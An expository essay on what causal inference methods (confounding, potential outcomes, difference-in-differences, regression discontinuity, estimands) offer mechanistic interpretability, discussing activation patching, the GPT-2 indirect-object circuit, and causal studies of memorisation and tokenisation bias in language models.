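# What causal inference methodology can and cannot offer mechanistic interpretability

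## Two research traditions and their shared vocabulary

Causal inference is the study of what an action causes, for example whether a drug lowers mortality or a training course raises employment. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists developed its methods to work with limited information, since a researcher sees each person under only one treatment and seldom knows everything that led the person to it. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies artificial neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's decisions well enough to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. Interpretability researchers can read and change every weight (the numbers that training sets) and every internal value of a network, then rerun it. Both fields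 make causal claims, and since about 2020 interpretability researchers have used concepts from causal inference to state and defend theirs. Some of those concepts serve only to make up for missing data, while others guard against mistakes that researchers can make even with complete data.

### Potential outcomes, confounding and identification

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) introduces the subject with a job-training programme. Each person who might enrol has two potential outcomes: Y(1), their employment outcome if they take the course, and Y(0), their outcome if they do not. The effect of the course on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). No data set contains this number, because each person either enrols or does not. Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Most researchers therefore estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1)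 − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean. The exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, such as this average, is called its estimand, and it is defined separately from the method used to compute it.

Comparing people who enrolled with people who did not will usually miss that target. Suppose 200 people hear of the course and half of them are highly motivated. 80 of the motivated people enrol, as do 20 of the others. Motivated people find work 70 per cent of the time without the course and 80 per cent with it, while the rates for the others are 30 and 40 per cent. The course therefore adds ten percentage points in both groups. Yet 72 of the 100 people who enrolled find work, compared with 38 of the 100 who did not, a gap of 34 points. Motivation is a confounder, a common cause of enrolment and employment that makes them correlate more than the course's effect alone would.

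A randomised trial removes this problem. If a coin flip decides who enrols, motivation has no influence on enrolment, and the two groups differ on average only in whether they take the course. Without a trial, a researcher who has recorded motivation can still recover the ten points by comparing people who enrolled with people who didn't, separately among the motivated and the rest. This method assumes "no unmeasured confounding", which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics L, enrolment A is independent of the potential outcomes, or A ⫫ Y(a) | L. The framework also assumes that the course is a single, well-defined treatment and that one person's enrolment does not affect other people's results.

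Identification means showing that the available data and stated assumptions allow only one value for a causal effect. Estimation means computing that value from a finite sample, with a margin of error. The difference matters most when a relevant variable is missing from the data. If nobody had recorded motivation, the gap would still be 34 points in a sample of two million people. The larger sample would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct the estimate.

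### How economics and epidemiology came to demand designs

Before the 1990s, much empirical work in economics answered causal questions by regression. Researchers modelled the outcome as a function of the treatment and other variables, then interpreted the coefficient on the treatment as its effect, usually without justifying that interpretation. In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer attacked the practice and urged sensitivity analysis, in which researchers show how much their results change with the specification. Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a job-training programme provided more direct evidence against the practice. The programme had assigned applicants at random, so LaLonde had an experimental estimate of its effect. He then replaced the randomised control group with comparison groups from national surveys, applied the standard econometric corrections, and found that many of them failed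 to reproduce the experimental estimate.

Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, judge that Leamer's remedy helped the profession but did not revolutionize it. They credit the improvement to research design, meaning the use of real experiments or natural ones, in which a rule or accident assigns the treatment in a way that resembles chance. David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage became a model for this approach. It compared the change in fast-food employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with the change in neighboring Pennsylvania, which had not. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Its key assumption, which readers can identify and dispute, is that employment in the two places would have moved in parallel if New Jersey had not raised its minimum wage.

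Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty with less opportunity to randomise, since nobody can assign people to smoke. They relied on cohort studies, which follow a group for years and record exposures and illnesses. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill proposed a list of signs for judging whether an observed association was causal, including its strength and whether the exposure came first. In 1986 James Robins took a more formal approach, extending potential outcomes to treatments that change over time. A drug taken this year alters a patient's health, which influences whether the patient takes the drug next year. Adjusting for health in the ordinary way then removes part of the drug's effect, but not adjusting for it leaves confounding. Robins's methods handle both problems, under assumptions that the researcher must write down. The effort to state exactly what a study is meant to estimate has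 since reached drug regulation, which is the subject of *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026).

Two bibliometric studies from 2026 measure how far the demand for research designs has spread. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, searched about 44,000 economics and finance papers for mentions of experimental and quasi-experimental methods. In 2024, 63 per cent of papers in applied microeconomics mentioned such methods, compared with 47 per cent in finance and 39 per cent in macroeconomics and other fields. The lower two figures roughly match the level in applied microeconomics in 2008–2010, and difference-in-differences accounts for most of the growth there.

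*The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 91,632 articles. Among quantitative studies that try to explain something, the share with an explicit design rose from 15 per cent in 2003 to 40 per cent in 2023. Only 22 per cent of the design-based observational studies reported a placebo test, which runs the analysis where the effect is known to be absent, and 6 per cent of the experimental papers had a pre-analysis plan. Both counts record what papers mention, which overstates how often the checks were done well, and the language model agreed with human coders on the research design in only 73 per cent of cases. Even so, it is fairly clear that researchers took up the designs faster than the accompanying checks.

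### Inside a transformer

Most interpretability research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. A layer's attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, reads mostly from those with high weights, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. The layer's feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

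An activation is any value the network computes between input and output, and the main experimental tools overwrite activations. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative: zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. In activation patching, which is more targeted, the researcher runs the model on a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information, then copies a component's activation from one run into the other. Copying corrupted values into the clean run is called noising, and the reverse is called denoising. If the output shifts, the component matters for the difference between the two inputs.

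Many such experiments together can support the claim that a particular subset of the network's components and connections, called a circuit, carries out a behaviour. Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.

Other tools look for information rather than effects. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons often react to several unrelated things and so make poor units of explanation.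 A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, chosen from a much longer learned list, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. Neither tool intervenes on the model, so a causal claim about a probe's direction or an autoencoder's feature needs a further experiment.

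### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". The paper scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e raised to 3.56). The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

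The task is still in use. The model can look nearly perfect at it when the right name only has to beat the other name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model, presumably because the right name there has to beat every other token.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sent along a chosen path with its value on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, then recorded how far the logit difference fell. In their account, the circuit has three main steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this on and steer attention away from John. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Including four supporting groups, the circuit contains 26 heads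 and uses 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position.

The circuit was highly faithful. When the experiments ablated everything else except the MLPs, it came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87 per cent of its performance. The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting duplicates, mentioning Mary twice should confuse it, and an added sentence about Mary raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With a control sentence that repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent.

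When the researchers ablated all the name-mover heads at once, however, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because "backup" heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. They also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. Removing randomly chosen heads gave small discrepancies, but a search for the worst choice found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect under study. So the circuit was faithful on the ordinary test but demonstrably incomplete, even though the researchers had full access to the model.

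### What interpretability borrowed, and when

Researchers were already editing activations in 2017 and 2018, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of the field (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) supplied the theory by applying mediation analysis to gender bias in language models. Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the paper's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Aspirin is the intermediate variable here, and in a language model it is a neuron. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 made "he" about 0.14 times as probable as "she"; with "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the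 text, set that neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measured how far the ratio moved.

Vig and colleagues took this framework mainly from a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's structural causal models, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, and an intervention replaces one equation with a constant while leaving the others unchanged. For an economy or a human body, it is a substantial assumption that the other equations stay the same. But a neural network is already a set of such equations, and overwriting an activation does not change the others. This fit largely explains why interpretability researchers turned to Pearl first.

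Geiger and colleagues followed in 2021 with causal abstraction, building on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern on structural models. A causal abstraction maps a network to a simpler causal model, and the two must agree under matching interventions. For example, a network might add three numbers, and the hypothesis might be that one location in it stores the sum of the first two. To test this, researchers can run the network on 1, 2 and 3 but overwrite that location with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

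Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses a similar logic but has different origins. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable between inputs. The method swaps all of them at random and checks whether the network maintains its performance. In a test of the textbook account of how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, the swaps preserved only 35 per cent of performance. With a revised account, they preserved 86 per cent. The post credits the indirect-object project and another group's work on heuristic explanations, and it draws little on the causal inference literature despite its name.

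The early borrowing came mainly from Pearl, although the idea of separating direct from indirect effects is older than his 2001 paper. Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland published on it in 1992, and Vig and colleagues cite them. Interpretability researchers lost little simply by choosing Pearl's language over potential outcomes, since the two often lead to compatible conclusions, as Wang, Richardson and Robins show. But they did not adopt the design-based tradition. They had little need for its designs, because a natural experiment is a substitute for the power to set the treatment, and they have that power. This explains less well why they didn't adopt placebo tests and stated assumptions either.

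Statistical proposals came later. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated the search for circuits as an estimation problem and found that small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. Three papers followed within three months in 2026. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, adopted the econometric norm of stating the assumptions behind a causal claim, but explicitly set aside the field's research designs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, returned to mediation analysis to derive what activation patching measures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treated the result of each intervention on a network as a potential outcome and the average of these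 results as the estimand, with error bounds that stay valid as results come in.

The two fields share many words but use some of them differently. In the causal literature, a mechanism is a chain from cause to effect, while interpretability researchers often use the word for whatever they find by reverse engineering, as Mueller and colleagues point out. "Identify" is more likely to mislead. When Wang and colleagues write that they identified certain heads, they mean that they found them, whereas an econometrician who identifies an effect has shown that the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Some interpretability papers also use "identifiability" in a third sense, to ask whether only one account of a model's computation passes the chosen tests. This property is better called the uniqueness of an explanation.

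## Confounding and unobserved outcomes

The fundamental problem of causal inference is that we can never observe both potential outcomes for the same unit (whatever receives the treatment). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the example of a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her school can record her test score at the end, but not the score she would have had after a year on the standard programme. Teaching her the standard programme the following year would not reveal that score, because she would be older and would already have taken the new programme.

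Holland's contrasting example is a light switch. Someone who flicks it on and off will feel sure of having seen both outcomes for the same room. This confidence depends on two assumptions: temporal stability (the room responds the same way whenever the test takes place) and causal transience (an earlier flick doesn't affect a later result). Holland would have doubted the result if the light had already been going on and off by itself. Scientists constantly rely on such assumptions, although he regarded them as untestable. Where they are implausible, as with the fourth-grader, researchers have to settle for averages.

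### Both outcomes in one network

Both of Holland's assumptions hold by construction for a trained network. The unit is one input, such as a prompt, and the treatment is a change to one activation. A researcher runs the prompt and records the output, then runs the prompt again with the activation overwritten. The weights stay the same and nothing carries over between runs, so the difference between the outputs is the effect of the change on that prompt. Nobody can observe the equivalent effect for an individual person. Rounding on parallel hardware can make identical runs differ very slightly, but a researcher can measure this by running the prompt twice with no change.

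Brady Neal's blog post *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* makes the same point about computer programs in general. Seeing a patient's outcome under the other treatment would require going back in time, but a programmer can edit the line that sets the treatment and run the program again.

The researcher also knows which variables influence which, because the network's program specifies the causal graph, whereas an economist has to propose one and defend it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, treats a transformer's compute graph as its causal graph. This graph describes only the network's own computation, so it does not imply that the network has learned what causes what in the world, and the study explicitly makes no such claim.

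A toy network shows how much the ability to intervene matters. Its input U is 0 or 1, a hidden neuron H copies the input, so H = U, and the output is Y = 2U + H. A researcher who only watches the network sees an output of 0 when H is 0 and 3 when H is 1, so H appears to have an effect of 3. If the researcher instead leaves U alone and overwrites H, changing it from 0 to 1 raises the output by only 1, from 0 to 1 when U is 0 and from 2 to 3 when U is 1. The input is a confounder because it determines H and also affects the output directly through the 2U term.

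Holland called the naive comparison the prima facie causal effect. When the true effect is the same for every unit, as it is here, the prima facie effect equals the true effect plus the difference that the two groups would have shown anyway:

3 = 1 + (2 − 0)

The runs with H at 1 would have produced an output of 2 even with H at 0, since their input was 1. The other runs would have produced 0.

The usual adjustment for the confounder U would not correct the error. It requires comparing runs with the same input but different values of H, and no such runs exist because H always equals U. In an observational study, the researcher could go no further because of this lack of overlap, but a researcher with full access to the model can create runs in which H and U differ. The figure of 3 is a real effect of changing the input, and the mistake is attributing it to H. A researcher might make the same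 mistake after noticing that some neuron is active whenever a model refuses a request.

### What the usual remedies still do

Random assignment would work in the toy network. If a coin flip set H on every run, the average output would be 2E[U] + 1 for heads and 2E[U] for tails, and the difference would be the correct value of 1. But the coin is unnecessary because researchers can run each input with both values of H. They still need random sampling, because GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and about 2 × 10^43 possible subsets of them, so they can test only a sample of ablations on a sample of prompts. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the choice of ablations and the choice of prompts are the only sources of randomness, because a fixed input under a fixed intervention always gives the same result.

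Economists use an instrumental variable when they cannot set the treatment themselves. The instrument shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome. Suppose an agency posts invitations to a job-training course to a random half of the unemployed, and the invitations raise enrolment by 20 percentage points and employment by 2. If the invitations affect employment only through enrolment, and discourage nobody from enrolling, the course raised employment by 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points among people who enrolled because they were invited. A researcher who can set an activation directly does not need an instrument. If the researcher can change only the prompt, it would rarely work as an instrument for an internal state, because a new prompt usually affects the output by many other routes too.

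Matching compares treated and untreated units that have the same recorded characteristics. It assumes no unmeasured confounding, an assumption that *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021) presents as the main route to causal claims in the machine-learning literature it surveys. Rerunning a prompt with an activation changed gives a perfect match, because both runs share every characteristic of the prompt, recorded or not. Matching therefore adds nothing when researchers measure an activation's effect this way, but it is still useful when they compare different texts.

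The assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome also holds between separate forward passes, provided that the software processes each input independently. It fails within a single pass if the researcher treats token positions as the units, because attention moves information between positions. It fails during training too, because an update on one text changes the model's predictions for other texts, as it must for the model to generalise.

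### Pearl's ladder

Full access also bears on a dispute about which causal questions interpretability can answer. The dispute uses Judea Pearl's classification of questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation, which he set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) and elsewhere. The usual notation, as in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), is P(y | x) for association, P(y | do(x)) for intervention and P(y_x | x′, y′) for a counterfactual. The last is the probability that the outcome would have been y under treatment x, given that the treatment was in fact x′ and the outcome y′.

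| Level | A question about a patient | A question about a network |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people who take aspirin have fewer headaches? | Does the model refuse more often when this neuron is active? |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | How often does the model refuse if we set this neuron to zero? |
| Counterfactual | I took no aspirin and my headache stayed. Would aspirin have cured it? | The model complied with this prompt. Would it have refused with the neuron at zero? |

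Answers at one level do not in general settle questions at the next. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example that fits a drug trial. In one world, half of all patients recover whatever they take and the other half never recover, so the drug has no effect on anyone. In another, a quarter always recover, a quarter never do, a quarter recover only with the drug and a quarter recover only without it. In either world, a randomised trial would find a recovery rate of 50 per cent in both groups. No experiment on these patients can distinguish the two worlds, even though the drug determines the outcome for half the patients in the second.

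Ibeling and Icard prove that in nearly all causal models, experimental results leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. They also prove that no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to remove this problem in general. They identify fully deterministic models as an exception. If every intervention has exactly one possible result, a list of those results answers every counterfactual question. A network running on a fixed prompt is such a model, and researchers know this from its program, so they do not need to establish it statistically.

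### Counterfactuals about activations

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply Pearl's ladder to interpretability and use it to check the wording of published claims. They place probes on the first level, and ablation and activation patching on the second. They define counterfactual claims as claims about what the output would have been for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention, and write that these "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

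In one example from Joshi and colleagues, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The counterfactual question is what it would have answered if layer 5 had held the values it takes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps: abduction infers the background conditions from the observed case, action changes the variable of interest, and prediction works out the consequences with the background conditions held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, standard activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural causal model that the other two require.

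But the network is that structural causal model. The researcher has all the background conditions of a forward pass, which are the prompt and the weights, whereas abduction about a headache relies on guesswork because nobody recorded the person's sleep, genes and much else. For the network, abduction means using the same prompt again, and prediction means running the rest of the forward pass. In the Eiffel Tower example, the answer follows even without an experiment. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the researcher replaces everything that layer 5 passes on, the later layers compute exactly what they would have computed for the Colosseum, so the model will give its Colosseum answer.

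The claim in the abstract is therefore too broad. A researcher can check what the output would have been under an unobserved intervention by performing it. Researchers can also check quantities that combine values from two different runs, which statisticians call cross-world quantities. No trial on people can measure these directly. Joshi and colleagues allow for this elsewhere in the paper. In an example about a prompt that tricked a model into a harmful answer, they accept that a certain change to the activations would have caused a refusal in that forward pass. They object only to extending the conclusion to other prompts without a further model, and this objection is sound.

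Studies that report only average effects can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. Suppose an ablation makes refusal more likely on half of the prompts and less likely, by the same amount, on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so a reader who sees only the average cannot distinguish it from an ablation that does nothing. The same can happen in a drug trial, where the effect on each patient cannot be observed. Interpretability researchers can measure the effect on each prompt, so they can avoid the problem by keeping those individual results.

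### Sampled text and human concepts

A forward pass ends in probabilities, and software usually turns these into text by drawing each token at random. These draws reintroduce background conditions that the researcher may not know. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) study what a given sentence would have been if the model had been edited before producing it. They point out that the answer depends on how the tokens are drawn, even among methods that give the same probabilities.

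Suppose a model gives three tokens, A, B and C, a probability of one third each, and an edit removes A and leaves B and C at one half each. If the model drew B before the edit, would it still have drawn B after it?

One common sampling method draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the tokens in order. Before the edit, B covers the range from 1/3 to 2/3. After the edit removes A, B covers the range below 1/2 and C the range above it, so an original B becomes a C half of the time. Another method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If B had the highest total before the edit, its total is still higher than C's once A is gone, so an original B never changes. Experiments on the probabilities cannot distinguish between these two answers.

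Researchers who generate the text themselves can recover the sampling noise by storing the random seed and replaying the draw. For existing text without a seed, they have to assume how the sampling was done. Ravfogel and colleagues assumed Gumbel noise, partly because decision research has long used such models, and inferred noise values that fit the observed sentence. They applied the approach to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b and found that common editing techniques had considerable side effects. For example, edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated continuations.

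A stored seed is not enough to answer counterfactual questions about human concepts. A safety team might ask whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as dangerous. The program has no variable for recognising danger, so the team needs a hypothesis about which activations carry the recognition, which values they would have taken, and what else would have been different. Holland held that a cause must be something that each unit could have received or not received, so schooling can be a cause of a pupil's test score but race or gender cannot. An activation easily meets this standard, but "recognising danger" meets it only through a hypothesis that ties it to activations, such as the mappings researchers test in causal abstraction.

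Joshi and colleagues are largely right about this kind of question. A researcher can compute the effects of a given change to the activations, but the computation does not establish that the change is an increase in honesty or a decrease in suspicion. In their example, a feature seems to represent honesty, but if the honest texts in the study are also the formal ones, the data support the label "formality" equally well.

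### Concepts that occur together

The honesty example is a case of confounding that full access does not remove. Suppose a researcher looks for a sentiment neuron using 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. Of the positive reviews, 80 are about films and 20 are about restaurants, while the negative reviews have the reverse split. A neuron that outputs 1 for films and 0 for restaurants, regardless of sentiment, will average 0.8 on the positive reviews and 0.2 on the negative ones, so it will look like a sentiment neuron.

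An ablation may seem to confirm the mistaken conclusion that the neuron responds to sentiment. If the model uses the topic to predict the next word, removing the neuron will change the output. The ablation correctly measures the neuron's effect on the output, but the relationship between sentiment and the neuron is still confounded, because topic drives the neuron and is correlated with sentiment in this sample. Patching has the same weakness, since an activation copied from a positive film review into a negative restaurant review brings the topic with it.

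Matching is useful again here. Among the film reviews alone, the neuron outputs 1 whether the review is positive or negative, so the apparent effect of sentiment disappears. The researcher could also intervene on the text by writing pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment. Either way, the researcher must first suspect that topic matters. If two concepts always occur together in the available text, there are no suitable examples to match. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts. Despite its mathematical guarantee, it cannot recover sentiment and topic separately if every pair that differs in one also differs in the other.

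### Effects of training

Holland's problem takes a different form when the treatment is part of training. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022), a study of how training settings affect a model's predictions and their explanations, contrasts this case with changing the input. Observing what a model does with another input takes one more forward pass, while observing what it would have done under another training setting takes a complete training run. The outcome under another setting can still be observed, and Neal's blog post gives a repeated training run as an example. For a large language model, though, repeating the run for every text or setting of interest would cost far too much.

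Economists' designs for observational data are useful here, and two studies have applied them to language models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measures memorisation, defined as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. Its measure of this ability is the text's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text. After training, researchers can observe the log-likelihood of each training text, but not what it would have been if the model had trained on everything except that text.

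The study estimates the missing value with difference-in-differences, the design used in the minimum-wage study of New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Suppose that between two saved versions of a model, the average log-likelihood of the texts it trains on in that interval rises by 40, while that of texts it never trains on rises by 25. General improvement at predicting text accounts for 25 of the 40, and the remaining 15 is the estimate of memorisation. The key assumption, called parallel trends, is that if the model had not trained on the first group, that group's average log-likelihood would have changed as much as the second group's did. The design also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which is almost certainly true of a computer program.

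The parallel trends assumption is easier to defend here than in most economic studies. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the model trains on each text at a random point. If the held-out texts also come from the same source, they form a randomised control group, and even a simple comparison of the two groups would be unbiased. Lesci and colleagues preferred difference-in-differences because it gives more precise estimates and allows the groups to differ at the outset, for instance when developers have removed duplicates from only one. Interference remains a complication because training on one group also changes the predictions for the held-out texts. The estimate therefore leaves out whatever the model learned from that group that helps with text in general.

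Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. They measured memorisation of 14,300 training texts and used 2,000 held-out texts for comparison, with measurements at 96 points during training. Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. On average, memorisation of a text fell after the model trained on it and levelled off after about 25,000 training steps. At the end of the first pass through the data, at step 95,000, the models had memorised the most recently seen texts best, and the researchers found no significant effect for many earlier groups. They could predict the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model from a model with 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers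 had earlier found that a text's position in training made no difference to its memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistical methods.

The alternatives have their own assumptions. Training several models with a text and several without it, then averaging over the runs, measures how much that type of model memorises on average, which may differ from what one model has memorised. Influence functions use calculus to estimate the effect of removing a text without retraining, but they require mathematical conditions that language models typically do not meet. Another common test checks whether a model can complete a text word for word from its opening. This assumes that a model not trained on the text would have failed, which is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a short, predictable one.

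The other study, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025), examines how much the probability a model assigns to a word depends on how the word is tokenised. A tokeniser might represent "hello" as one token or as two, such as "he" and "llo", and an ideal model would assign the word the same probability either way. Comparing words that have their own token with words that don't would be misleading, because tokenisers give single tokens to frequent words, which models predict better anyway.

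Their solution was regression discontinuity, a design for treatments that depend on a cut-off. If students above a certain mark receive a scholarship, researchers can compare those just above the mark with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike in other respects. Byte-pair encoding, a popular method for building tokenisers, also has a cut-off. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, until it has added a set number of tokens. With a limit of 32,000, the last token added and the first one left out differ very little. The key assumption is continuity, meaning that if the cut-off had no effect, the average log-probability would change smoothly across it. Because developers fix the limit in advance, there is little reason to expect anything else to jump at that point.

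Testing the design required new tokenisers and new models because developers rarely publish the candidate tokens left out of the vocabulary. In a model with 57 million parameters, character strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 for the same strings without their own token. The difference of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string about 18 times as probable (e^2.88). In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 candidates around the cut-off but stabilised with at least 1,000 on each side.

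Strictly, these numbers apply only to strings near the cut-off. Lesci and colleagues think the result extends further, because log-probability hardly changed with rank within the range they examined. However, they found a weaker effect with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings at the cut-off are more common. This suggests that tokenisation may affect very common words less.

### Finished models and closed models

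Many claims about training come from comparing models that already exist. These models often differ in size, data, tokeniser and training settings, and there are usually too few of them to adjust for all of these differences. In the tokenisation study, the effect of tokenisation grew as a single model improved during training, but across models with different vocabulary sizes, the better models showed a smaller effect. Someone comparing only finished models could therefore conclude that better models are either more or less sensitive to tokenisation, depending on which models they compared.

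Even Pythia, whose models all trained on the same data, does not isolate the effect of size. The larger models generally had lower learning rates, and Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation varies with the learning rate. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from that difference. Bounds on unmeasured confounding, a form of sensitivity analysis, are useful for such comparisons, though they have no use within a forward pass.

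When a model is available only through a company's interface, users can still measure the effects of changes to the input by running two versions of a prompt and comparing the answers. But this comparison assumes temporal stability, which may fail because the company may update the model, change its hidden instructions or draw each answer with a different random seed. A difference between two answers may then come from one of these sources rather than from the change to the prompt. Repeating each prompt many times in random order guards against some of this, so random assignment becomes useful again.

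These precautions do not reveal the effect of an internal component. The toy network with Y = 2U + H outputs 0 for an input of 0 and 3 for an input of 1. A network with Y = 3U would do the same, and so would one with Y = 3H, as long as H copies the input. The effect of H is 1 in the original network, 0 in the second and 3 in the third, but we cannot tell the networks apart by querying them, however many queries we make.

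## Estimands and their uncertainty

Researchers with full access to a network can measure the effect of any change on any prompt, but they still have to decide which effect to measure. Published claims often don't fully specify that effect. For example, "this attention head matters for the task" could refer to many quantities, some of which may be large while others are close to zero for the same head.

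### Estimands in medicine and sociology

Drug regulators have detailed rules for this decision. The International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns these rules across countries, agreed on a common framework in November 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) sets out this framework, which separates the estimand from the estimator (the method of computing it from the data) and the estimate (the resulting number). *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists the five components of an estimand: the population, the treatments, the endpoint (the outcome recorded), the summary measure, and the handling of intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and change what the outcome means.

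Rescue medication is a typical intercurrent event. Suppose a painkiller lowers pain by 20 points compared with a placebo when patients take nothing else. In the trial, half of the placebo group also take a rescue drug that lowers their pain by 20 points, while nobody on the painkiller needs it. The average difference between the groups is then 10 points. Ten points is the effect of prescribing the painkiller when patients may add other drugs, and 20 points is its effect when no other drug is available. Both are legitimate estimands, and under the FDA guideline, researchers should choose between them before designing the trial, so that the available data and methods do not determine the choice.

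*What Is Your Estimand?* (Lundberg et al., 2021) similarly argues that sociologists should state every study's target in terms that do not depend on a statistical model. The target combines a quantity defined for each unit, such as the effect of a degree on one person's earnings, with the population over which to average it.

### Turning "this head matters" into a quantity

The same components apply to an ablation.

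| Component | Painkiller trial | Ablation of an attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with migraine | Prompts from a stated source |
| Treatments | Painkiller or placebo | The head's average output or its normal output |
| Endpoint | Pain score after two hours | Logit of the right name minus logit of the wrong name |
| Summary measure | Difference in means | Mean change across prompts |
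| Intercurrent events | Rescue medication | Responses of other heads |

The last row matters for the indirect-object circuit, where backup heads mask the loss of the name movers, much as rescue medication shrinks the difference in the trial. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs would measure a different effect, probably a larger one. This takes only one more run of the network, whereas estimating the effect without rescue medication in a trial requires assumptions about the patients who took it.

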